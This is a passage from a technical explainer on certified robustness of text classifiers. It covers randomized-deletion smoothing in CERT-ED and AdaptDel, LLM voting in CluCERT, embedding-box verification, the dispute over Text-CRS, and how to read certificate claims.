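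Removing words does much less damage. Among the copies of the original text, a share p^r happen to lack all *r* of the removed words, and these are distributed exactly like copies of the attacked text. Only 1 − m of all the original's copies get wrong votes. Even if every one of those lacks the removed words, the wrong share on the attacked text is at most

(1 − m)/p^r

In the example, this stays below one half for up to 30 removed words.

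A substitution weakens the guarantee more than an insertion or a deletion because it removes one word and inserts another but counts as a single edit. Huang and colleagues conclude in CERT-ED that the guarantee is lowest when all *r* edits are substitutions. The radius of 6 therefore holds for any mixture of six insertions, deletions and substitutions. The general proof starts from the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, since any copy made only from those words can come from either text. Insertions shift every later word, which was a problem for LipsLev, but the shift has no effect here because the surviving words are joined without gaps.

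### How the deletion rate limits the radius

The same formula shows how much the method can ever certify. Even if every copy votes for the correct class, m is 1 and the guaranteed share is p^r, which must exceed one half. At p = 0.9, no text can have a radius above 6, however good the base classifier is. A higher deletion rate raises this ceiling but leaves less to read:

| Deletion rate | Largest possible radius | Words left of 200, on average | Words left of 20, on average |
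|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 40 | 4 |
| 90% | 6 | 20 | 2 |
| 95% | 13 | 10 | 1 |
| 99% | 68 | 2 | 0.2 |

Twenty random words from a 200-word review may well reveal whether the reviewer liked the film, but two words from a 20-word sentence often won't, and about 12% of that sentence's copies are empty. The base classifier has to give all empty copies the same label. If that label is "positive", the correct label for a negative 20-word sentence gets at most 88% of the votes, which limits the radius to at most 4.

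Program files are long enough to classify even after almost all of their bytes are deleted. RS-Del reached a certified accuracy of 91% at 128 edited bytes with MalConv, a malware detector. With a simple majority vote, certifying 128 edits requires a deletion rate of at least 99.46%, which leaves about one byte in 185.

For CERT-ED, Huang and colleagues trained RoBERTa on five text datasets and tried deletion rates of 80%, 90% and 95%. The table shows the rate they highlight for each dataset. SpamAssassin contains emails, LUN reliable and unreliable news, and SatNews real and satirical news. The last column is calculated from the formula.

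| Texts | Average words | Clean accuracy, no smoothing | Clean accuracy, smoothed | Deletion rate | Median radius | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 94.84% | 93.33% | 80% | 2 | 3 |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.47% | 88.26% | 90% | 2 | 6 |
| SpamAssassin | 228 | 98.02% | 97.81% | 90% | 6 | 6 |
| LUN | 270 | 99.16% | 98.28% | 90% | 6 | 6 |
| SatNews | 385 | 94.22% | 92.07% | 95% | 8 | 13 |

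On SpamAssassin and LUN, at least half of the test texts reach the maximum radius, so the deletion rate limits the radius more than the classifier does. A typical spam email contains so much evidence that a tenth of its words is enough to identify it. On IMDB, the classifier is the main limit. The median review has a radius of 2, which requires 69% of the votes. A radius of 3 requires 77%, so the median review's vote share is between the two. Huang and colleagues suggest that the sentiment of a review is more likely to depend on a single word, such as "not".

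On the short AG News items, deleting more words soon stops helping. Raising the deletion rate from 80% to 90% increased the median radius from 2 to 3 but lowered clean accuracy to 91.72%. At 95%, the radius was still 3 and clean accuracy fell to 87.75%. Even that accuracy is perhaps surprisingly high, since an average item then has fewer than two words left to indicate which of four topics it covers.

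Smoothing also makes a classifier harder to attack in practice. On 1,000 IMDB reviews, TextFooler reduced the accuracy of unsmoothed RoBERTa to 8.0% and that of CERT-ED to 54.0%. Some of that difference may come from the vote hiding the effect of single edits, as it did for SAFER and RanMASK in tests by Li and colleagues. Huang and colleagues also count an attack as failed if it takes more than ten minutes, which favours slow classifiers. On SatNews, every run of the CLARE attack against CERT-ED hit this limit, so the reported 93.2% accuracy under attack is the clean accuracy on those texts.

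### Estimating the vote from a sample

The certificate needs the exact vote share *m*, but a 200-word text has 2^200, or about 10^60, possible patterns of deletion. The tester has to estimate *m* from a sample:

1. Make 1,000 random copies and take the most frequent label as the answer.
2. Make 4,000 new copies and count the votes for that label.
3. Calculate a lower bound on *m* that is too high in at most 5% of repetitions.
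4. Put the lower bound into the formula for the radius.

CERT-ED uses these sample sizes. The second step must use new copies because if a label won the first sample by luck, its share of the votes in that sample would be misleadingly high. If the two samples have different winners, the text gets a radius of 0.

Suppose that 3,920 of the 4,000 copies, or 98%, vote for World. The lower bound is then about 97.6%, and with p = 0.9 and two classes the radius is still 6. If there are only 100 copies and 98 vote for World, the bound drops to 93.8% and the radius to 5. Greater confidence requires few extra copies. If the tester allows an error in only one text in 1,000 instead of one in 20, the bound for the 3,920 votes is about 97.2%, and the radius remains 6.

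The 5% chance of error applies to each text separately, so among 1,000 certified texts, an average of up to 50 lower bounds could be too high. Most of these errors would be harmless, because an overestimate matters only if it raises the radius to the next whole number.

A second sampling error arises when the classifier is in use. The certificate applies to the exact vote share on the attacked text, but the running program only estimates that share from a sample. In the example, six substitutions could bring the true share down to 51.1%. A vote among 1,000 copies would then give the wrong label nearly a quarter of the time, even though the certificate is correct. After five substitutions, the true share is at least 57.0%, and the same vote gives the wrong label less than once in 100,000 times. An operator who wants the program to match the certificate therefore has to use more copies for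 texts near the limit or claim a slightly smaller radius.

Most of the computing time goes to running the model 5,000 times for each text. Deletion makes these runs faster because the copies are short. At a deletion rate of 90%, the 5,000 copies together contain about 500 times as many words as the original, compared with 5,000 times if the program masks words instead. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) measured 3.3 seconds per IMDB review for CERT-ED on an A100 GPU and 13.3 seconds for RanMASK. An operator who needs only the answer can skip the 4,000 copies used for the certificate, but still has to run the model many times for every message.

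### Deleting more from longer texts

A single deletion rate suits texts of one length. If a 231-word review remains readable with 23 words left, a 1,000-word review probably does too, yet a fixed rate of 90% leaves 100 of its words and limits it to a radius of 6. AdaptDel therefore makes the rate depend on the number of words *n*:

deletion rate = max(p_min, 1 − k/n)

For long texts, this leaves *k* words on average, whatever the length. On IMDB, with a minimum deletion rate of 90% and k = 23, the program deletes 95% of a 460-word review and 97.7% of a 1,000-word one. The ceiling for substitutions rises to 13 and 29, respectively. Without the minimum rate, which is for short texts, the program would delete only 54% of a 50-word review, limiting the radius to 1. It would delete at most half of a review of 46 words or fewer, and the radius would be 0.

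The proof becomes harder because inserting or deleting words changes the text's length and therefore its deletion rate. With a fixed rate, the original and edited texts produce any copy they share with probabilities that differ by a factor that depends only on the lengths of the two texts, so the factor is the same for every shared copy. When the longer text has a higher rate, the factor varies with the copy's length, because the longer text produces short copies relatively more often and long copies less often. The effect on the vote then depends on which copies were classified correctly, but the tester knows only how many were.

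Huang and colleagues again assume the worst case, in which the correct votes came from the copies that lose the most probability when the length changes. Finding this case is a version of the knapsack problem. A program must choose copies whose total probability under the original text reaches the required vote share, while keeping their total probability under the attacked text as low as possible. The ratio of the two probabilities depends only on how many words a copy keeps, so the program can sort the copies by length and add them in that order until it reaches the required share.

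The program repeats this calculation for every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions within a given radius, and increases the radius until the guarantee fails. There is no longer a short formula, but the extra work takes less than 5% of the running time.

The variant AdaptDel+ groups texts by length and searches the training data for the best number of words to keep in each group, which took 8 to 12 hours of GPU time per collection. Huang and colleagues compared both versions with CERT-ED's fixed deletion rate of 90%, using RoBERTa, 1,000 copies to predict and 4,000 to certify. On Yelp, the model predicts a rating from one to five stars. Each cell gives clean accuracy and, for the smoothed models, the mean certified radius, with misclassified texts counted as 0.

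| Texts | No smoothing | Fixed rate | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 69.25% | 58.57% / 0.75 | 56.98% / 0.99 | 56.22% / 0.77 |
| IMDB | 93.48% | 88.26% / 2.35 | 87.99% / 2.86 | 88.06% / 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin | 98.02% | 97.81% / 5.03 | 97.73% / 6.25 | 96.93% / 12.35 |
| LUN | 99.16% | 98.20% / 4.94 | 97.88% / 5.65 | 95.09% / 10.69 |

The paper's results table lists the IMDB figures under SpamAssassin and the SpamAssassin figures under Yelp, but a second table repeats several of these figures under the correct dataset names.

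Huang and colleagues report that their methods increase the mean radius by over 50% on average, but the two versions differ greatly. AdaptDel improves on the fixed rate by 14% to 32%. AdaptDel+ more than doubles the radius on SpamAssassin and LUN, but adds only 18% on IMDB and 3% on Yelp. None of the methods does well on Yelp, where smoothing lowers clean accuracy by more than ten percentage points and the average radius is at most one word.

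They also measure the size of the certified region, the number of different texts within the radius, and report an increase in its median of up to 30 orders of magnitude. On SpamAssassin, the median grows from about 10^39 texts to 10^73. With a vocabulary of 50,265 words, each additional edit multiplies the number of texts by several hundred thousand, so the same improvement looks less dramatic when measured by the mean radius, which rises from 5 words to 12.

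Much of the gain from AdaptDel+ seems to come from deleting more words overall, and less from adapting the rate to each text. When Huang and colleagues raised AdaptDel's minimum rate from 90% to 95%, its mean radius on SpamAssassin rose from 6.25 to 11.58, with almost no change in clean accuracy. In the earlier CERT-ED tests, a fixed rate of 95% gave a median region of about 10^61 texts on LUN. The median was 10^38 at a fixed 90% and 10^67 for AdaptDel+, so raising the fixed rate to 95% achieved most of that 29-order-of-magnitude increase without any adaptation.

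Adaptation helps most clearly on long texts. On Yelp, results were mixed for the shorter half of the reviews, but both versions certified considerably more edits in the longest quarter. They also keep computing time down. AdaptDel+ took 1.8 to 2.5 seconds to certify a text, compared with 2.6 to 4.8 seconds for the fixed rate.

### Large language models as voters

Smoothing suits large language models because it needs only their answers, but these models have rarely been trained on texts with most of the words missing. One solution is *denoising*, which repairs each copy before the model reads it. SelfDenoise, from 2024, has a language model fill in the masked words. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, use a cheaper procedure:

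1. A language model ranks the words of the text by importance, and the program keeps a fixed number of the most important ones.
2. The program selects random words in the shortened text and replaces them with synonyms, found mainly through WordNet, to produce 1,000 copies.
3. It groups the copies by meaning, using sentence embeddings, and keeps only the largest group.
4. The model labels these copies, and the votes determine the answer and the radius.

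They tested this on ChatGPT-3.5, an old model by 2026, with 2,000 examples each from the familiar SST-2 and AG News collections and from GSM8K, a collection of math word problems where the votes are for the final number. All the methods in the table work on the shortened texts, and the figures are average certified radii, measured in words.

| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
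| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without grouping | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

Grouping the copies adds about a tenth of a word to the average radius. CluCERT's clearer advantage is speed, since looking up synonyms made it about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise. It still needs up to 1,000 answers from the model per text, or about two million for each collection. If a provider replaced the model but kept its name, every certificate would become obsolete.

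These radii are not proven, however. The proof assumes that two copies are identical when none of the changed words stays visible. That is true if a program fills each gap using only the visible words, but CluCERT uses a synonym of the hidden word. If an attacker changes "good" to "awful", copies of the original may contain "fine" where copies of the attacked text contain "dreadful". The change can therefore affect the vote even after the word is replaced. Keeping only the largest group causes a similar problem, because the attack can also change which copies belong to that group.

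Wang and colleagues also multiply the possible loss of votes by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which stands for how often the model's answer changes when a changed word stays visible. A proof would need the highest value that any allowed attack could produce, or the safe value of 1. They instead use the correct class's vote share, assuming that the model's answer is roughly independent of whether the changed words are visible. An attacker chooses words to violate that assumption. With 200 words, 20 of them visible, and a vote of 70% to 30%, using the vote share instead of 1 raises the radius from 2 to 3.

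Finally, the radius applies to changes in the shortened text, but an attacker edits the full text. One edit to it could change how the other words rank, so the program would keep different words and the shortened text would change in several places.

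## Judging what a certificate promises

A certificate can be mathematically correct without guaranteeing what its reader wants. The reader usually wants a classifier whose answer changes exactly when the correct label does. No program can list all the texts that share a label, so a proof has to use a set that a program can define, such as all texts within two edits of the original. The mismatch between these two sets is called the *specification problem*.

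### Sets that miss some texts and include the wrong ones

A synonym list misses most rewordings. "It was a waste of two hours" and "I want those two hours back" express the same opinion, but no series of word-for-word swaps turns one into the other, so a certificate for the first sentence does not cover the second. Some swaps on a list also change the correct label. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) point out in *NLP Verification* that replacing "good" with "best" can change whether one sentence follows from another, which is what an SNLI classifier has to decide.

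This second problem is worse for edit-distance sets. "This film is bad" and "this film is not good" are both one word edit away from "this film is good". If a classifier labels the original correctly, a certificate with radius 1 guarantees that it gives the other two sentences the same label, which is wrong for both.

The same reasoning limits every classifier. Suppose two texts with different correct labels are *d* edits apart, and a classifier labels both correctly with certified radii r₁ and r₂. Then

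r₁ + r₂ < d

If the radii added up to *d* or more, some text on the shortest path between the two texts would lie within both radii and would have to be given two labels. For "good" and "bad", *d* is 1, so both radii must be 0. This limit depends only on the correct labels, so better training or a tighter proof cannot raise it.

The limit matters less for fake-news detection, which usually relies on features of the whole article, as Huang and colleagues note in the CERT-ED paper. But a few words can also change the correct label of a long text. If a legitimate email has a radius of 6 words, the median for SpamAssassin at a deletion rate of 90%, the filter is certain to keep accepting it after someone inserts "confirm your password at this link". At a deletion rate of 99%, the median radius rose to 25 words, enough for a complete fraudulent message. A larger radius is therefore an improvement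 only if the edits within it leave the correct label unchanged.

### Classifiers that ignore real changes

A classifier that ignores its input and gives every text the same label is robust on every text it labels correctly, whatever the perturbation set. RanMASK seems to have come close to this when Huang and colleagues ran it on IMDB with 95% of the words hidden. Its accuracy was 50.00%, exactly what a constant label would score, yet they report a median certified radius of 2.

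Most cases are harder to spot because clean accuracy stays high. *Text-CRS*, which certifies classifiers against reordered words, shuffles the words of every copy before the vote. When it shuffles the whole text, the vote cannot depend on word order, so "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" must get the same label. BERT still reached a certified accuracy of 91.8% on IMDB in this setting, compared with 91.52% for an ordinary BERT classifier on unaltered reviews. Film reviews apparently contain so many opinionated words that word order adds little, so a classifier that ignores it loses little accuracy on this benchmark.

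Detecting this kind of insensitivity requires a second test set, in which small edits change the correct label. People label the edited texts, and the tester counts how often the classifier gives the new label. Suppose classifiers A and B both have 90% clean accuracy, but A has 40% certified accuracy and B has 70%. On 200 reviews whose label a small edit has reversed, A changes its answer 160 times and B only 90 times. Part of B's advantage in certified accuracy then comes from ignoring words that affect the correct label.

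A proof can also limit how insensitive a model is to changes in its input. Casadio and colleagues describe 2020 work in which Welbl and colleagues used interval bounds to verify that a model does not become more confident as words are deleted from its input. That requirement covers only deletions, so a model can meet it and still fail to respond to an inserted "not".

### Regions with few sentences in them

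Many proofs cover a region of embedding space instead of a list of texts. The region contains infinitely many points, but only finitely many texts of any given length exist, so almost none of the points correspond to a text. Casadio and colleagues call the mismatch between these regions and the meanings they are supposed to represent the *embedding gap*.

The gap matters little for the boxes of Jia and colleagues, which contain every allowed text by construction. It matters more for a ball of fixed size around a sentence's vector. If the ball contains no other sentence, a proof about it establishes only the classifier's label for the original sentence, which running the classifier once would have shown.

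Casadio and colleagues therefore report two quantities:

verifiability = regions proven robust / all regions

generalisability = test sentences whose vectors lie in some region / all test sentences

Researchers found that with balls of fixed size, the share of balls that can be verified falls as the share of reworded sentences inside them rises. In an invented example, robustness might be provable for 95 of 100 small balls, each around one sentence, but those balls might contain only 5 of 1,000 rewordings. Larger balls might contain 600 of the rewordings, but only 10 could be proved robust. Judged by verifiability alone, the small balls would look excellent despite containing almost none of the rewordings.

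Their alternative starts with variants of a sentence, which a program generates by misspelling words, changing words or rewording the whole sentence. The program converts each variant into a vector, rotates the vectors so that a box will fit them more tightly, and draws the smallest box around them. The convex hull would fit better still, but the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If the box contains a known sentence from another class, the program moves one side inwards to exclude it.

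Casadio and colleagues tried this on 6,800 questions, some of which ask whether the user is talking to a machine, and on 2,917 medical and non-medical queries. They report that the boxes were easier to verify and generalised better than balls, partly because of their size and partly because of their shape. Training the classifier on the worst points inside the boxes also made it easier to verify than training on the worst points inside balls or adding the variants to the training data.

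These proofs guarantee less than they may seem to, because they cover only a network of about 10,000 parameters that takes sentence vectors as input. They don't cover Sentence-BERT, the much larger model that produces the vectors. A new rewording isn't guaranteed to fall in a verified box, so a program has to compute its vector and check whether it does.

A box can also contain sentences with the wrong meaning. A language model reworded "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the system is human. If the new sentence's vector falls inside a verified box, the classifier is guaranteed to give it the wrong label. Casadio and colleagues call this an embedding error and recommend reporting how often it occurs. Generalisability has a similar weakness because the sentences used to measure it are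 also written by a program. If the same program wrote the sentences used to build the boxes, a high score is little evidence that the boxes contain other kinds of rewording.

### The dispute over Text-CRS

*Text-CRS* claims to be the first framework that certifies text classifiers against all four common word-level operations. It uses a different kind of randomness for each:

- For synonym substitution, it replaces words at random and favours the closest synonyms.
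- For reordering, it shuffles the words within groups or throughout the text.
- For insertion, it shuffles the whole text and adds random noise to the embeddings.
- For deletion, it shuffles the whole text and blanks out random words.

Certified accuracy averages 90.2% when the best noise level is used for each combination of operation, dataset and model. The undefended models average 91.22% accuracy on unaltered texts. Each certificate uses 100,000 copies and has a confidence of at least 99.9%.

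The paper also claims an average certified accuracy of 81.7% against five published attacks, 64 percentage points above SAFER. Most of that lead comes from scoring SAFER, which covers only substitutions, at 0% on the four attacks that reorder, insert or delete words. On TextFooler, the one attack both methods cover, the paper's method averages 88.0% and SAFER 86.5%. All the altered texts came from attacks on undefended models, so this is also only a replay test.

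Huang and colleagues left the framework out of their comparisons with CERT-ED because they consider its certificates vacuous as guarantees about edit distance. They object to how it represents a deletion. Every text occupies a fixed number of positions, and the certificate limits the total distance that words move between them. Deleting the first word of a text that fills 200 positions moves the other 199 words forward by one place each and the new blank back by 199 places, a total of 398. The published formula never allows more than 200, even if the classifier assigns every copy to the same class. In general, deleting the first of *n* words needs a limit of 2(n − 1), which exceeds *n* for any text of more than two words. Huang and colleagues repeat the objection in the AdaptDel paper, saying that such certificates typically fail to cover edit-distance changes of any size.

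In its favour, *Text-CRS* limits its guarantee to changes that stay within two limits, one on the movement of words and one on changes to their embeddings. A deletion near the end of a text moves few words and can meet both. But the paper also says that a deletion radius of 2 means up to two words can be deleted, which is true only if the deletions also stay within the movement limit.

The objection is correct about the published radii, but it does not show that the smoothed classifier is fragile to deletions. Because the program shuffles every copy completely, the original word order has no effect on the vote, and there is no need to limit how far words move. The argument used for removed words in random deletion then also applies to blanked words, as long as the text fits into the available positions. If half the words are blanked and 95% of the copies vote correctly, at most 0.05/0.5³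 = 40% of the copies vote incorrectly after three deletions. With two classes, that would be a valid certificate for any three deleted words.

This repair does not work for the insertion certificates. Huang and colleagues point out that the embedding radius is always smaller than the greatest distance between two words, so the certificate cannot cover the insertion of an arbitrary word. Consistent with this, *Text-CRS* estimates that with BERT and an embedding radius of 2, the certificate covers about 53% of insertions when the new word is one of the five nearest to the word it displaces in the calculation, and about 11% when it is one of the 50 nearest.

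### Why headline figures do not compare

Certificates can't be compared just by counting the texts each one covers. Take a 200-word review in which 40 words have eight synonyms each. Allowing any of those words to be swapped for a synonym gives a set of 9^40, or about 10^38, texts. Allowing up to six words to be replaced with any others from a vocabulary of 50,000 gives about 10^39. The six-word set is larger, but neither set contains the other. The synonym set includes texts with all 40 words changed, while the six-word set includes texts where "good" becomes "bad". They share only the texts with at most six synonym swaps, which number about 10^12, or one in 10^26 of the synonym set.

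Huang and colleagues use such counts to compare CERT-ED, which covers insertions and deletions, with RanMASK, which covers only replacements. On AG News, both methods have a median radius of 2 at a rate of 80%, and the median set size is about 10^12.65 for CERT-ED and 10^12.25 for RanMASK. CERT-ED's set is therefore at least about 2.5 times as large, and perhaps 25 times, because its count is a lower bound. For a tester who expects insertions, the difference is much greater than these ratios, because RanMASK doesn't cover insertions.

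The table compares the main methods on IMDB, except for the linear bounds, which come from Yelp reviews.

| Method | Allowed changes | Model | Type of proof | Cost per text | Clean accuracy | Certified result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Every word, from a list of substitutes | CNN | Deterministic | 0.005 s | 81% | 74.2% |
| Linear bounds | One word's embedding, within a distance | Three-layer transformer | Deterministic | 24–27 s on small models | – | Average distance 0.072 |
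| LipsLev | One character* | One-layer CNN | Deterministic | About 0.01 s on AG News | 74.57% | 31.37% |
| SAFER | Synonyms | BERT, by vote | Probabilistic, 99% | 5,000 runs | – | 86.4%, radius not stated |
| Text-CRS, synonyms | Synonyms, with a limit on total rank | BERT, by vote | Probabilistic, 99.9% | 100,100 runs | – | 89.6%, radius not stated |
| RanMASK | Replaced words | RoBERTa, by vote | Probabilistic, 95% | 13.3 s | 86.87% | At least 50% at two edits |
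| CERT-ED | Inserted, deleted or replaced words | RoBERTa, by vote | Probabilistic, 95% | 3.3 s | 88.26% | At least 50% at two edits |
| AdaptDel+ | Inserted, deleted or replaced words | RoBERTa, by vote | Probabilistic, 95% | 1.8–2.5 s | 88.06% | Average radius 2.77 |

*Proven for replacements, but not yet for insertions and deletions.

SAFER's certified accuracy comes from the tests in *Text-CRS*, and its confidence and number of runs from a table by Casadio and colleagues.

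The 89.6% for synonyms isn't directly comparable to the 74.2% for IBP, because the certificates cover different sets of changes. IBP's certificates cover changing every word that has substitutes at once. In *Text-CRS*, swapping a word for its closest synonym uses up 1 unit of the radius, and swapping it for its eighth closest uses up 8. Covering eight synonyms for each of 40 words would take a radius of 320. At the low noise level that produced the 89.6%, the paper's formula gives a radius of at most about 89, even if all 100,000 copies agree. Certified accuracy falls as the required radius grows, so the 89.6% probably includes every correctly labelled text with any positive radius.

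### Questions to ask of a certificate

Which texts a certificate covers depends partly on what counts as one edit. CERT-ED splits text into words at spaces, so a misspelled word counts as one replacement, however many letters are wrong. Changing "cannot" to "can not" counts as two edits, one replacement and one insertion.

A certificate's meaning also depends on which text is at the centre of the set. In published tests, this is an unaltered text with a known label. A program in use can only centre the set on the text it receives, which an attacker may already have altered. A radius of 3 then means that the original would have got the same label if the attacker made at most three edits, but the certificate does not show whether that label is correct.

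A proof of robustness applies to a specific model. That model may be a vote, as in CERT-ED, or only the last part of a system, as in the work of Casadio and colleagues. An operator who skips the vote to save time, or replaces the model that computes the sentence vectors, can no longer rely on the proof.

A certificate based on a probabilistic proof has some chance of being wrong. Casadio and colleagues give 0.01% as the typical error rate for such proofs, but their table of smoothing methods lists allowed error rates from 0.1% to 5% per text. Deterministic proofs have no such allowance, though a mistake in the mathematics or the program can still invalidate them.

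*What does the classifier do with ordinary texts?* An evaluation should report certified accuracy alongside clean accuracy and, for a spam filter, the share of legitimate messages it blocks. It should also include the test with small edits that reverse the label.

A certificate gives no information about changes just outside the set it covers. A text with a certified radius of 2 may withstand ten edits or fail at three, and a method without a certificate for some kind of change may still resist it well. Huang and colleagues attacked two smoothed classifiers, RanMASK and CERT-ED, on AG News with CLARE, which can insert words. RanMASK kept 77.3% accuracy, although its certificates do not cover insertions, and CERT-ED kept 67.9%. But the ten-minute limit on the attack favoured RanMASK because it is slower, so CLARE made an average of only 4,253 queries per text against it, compared with 8,891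 against CERT-ED.
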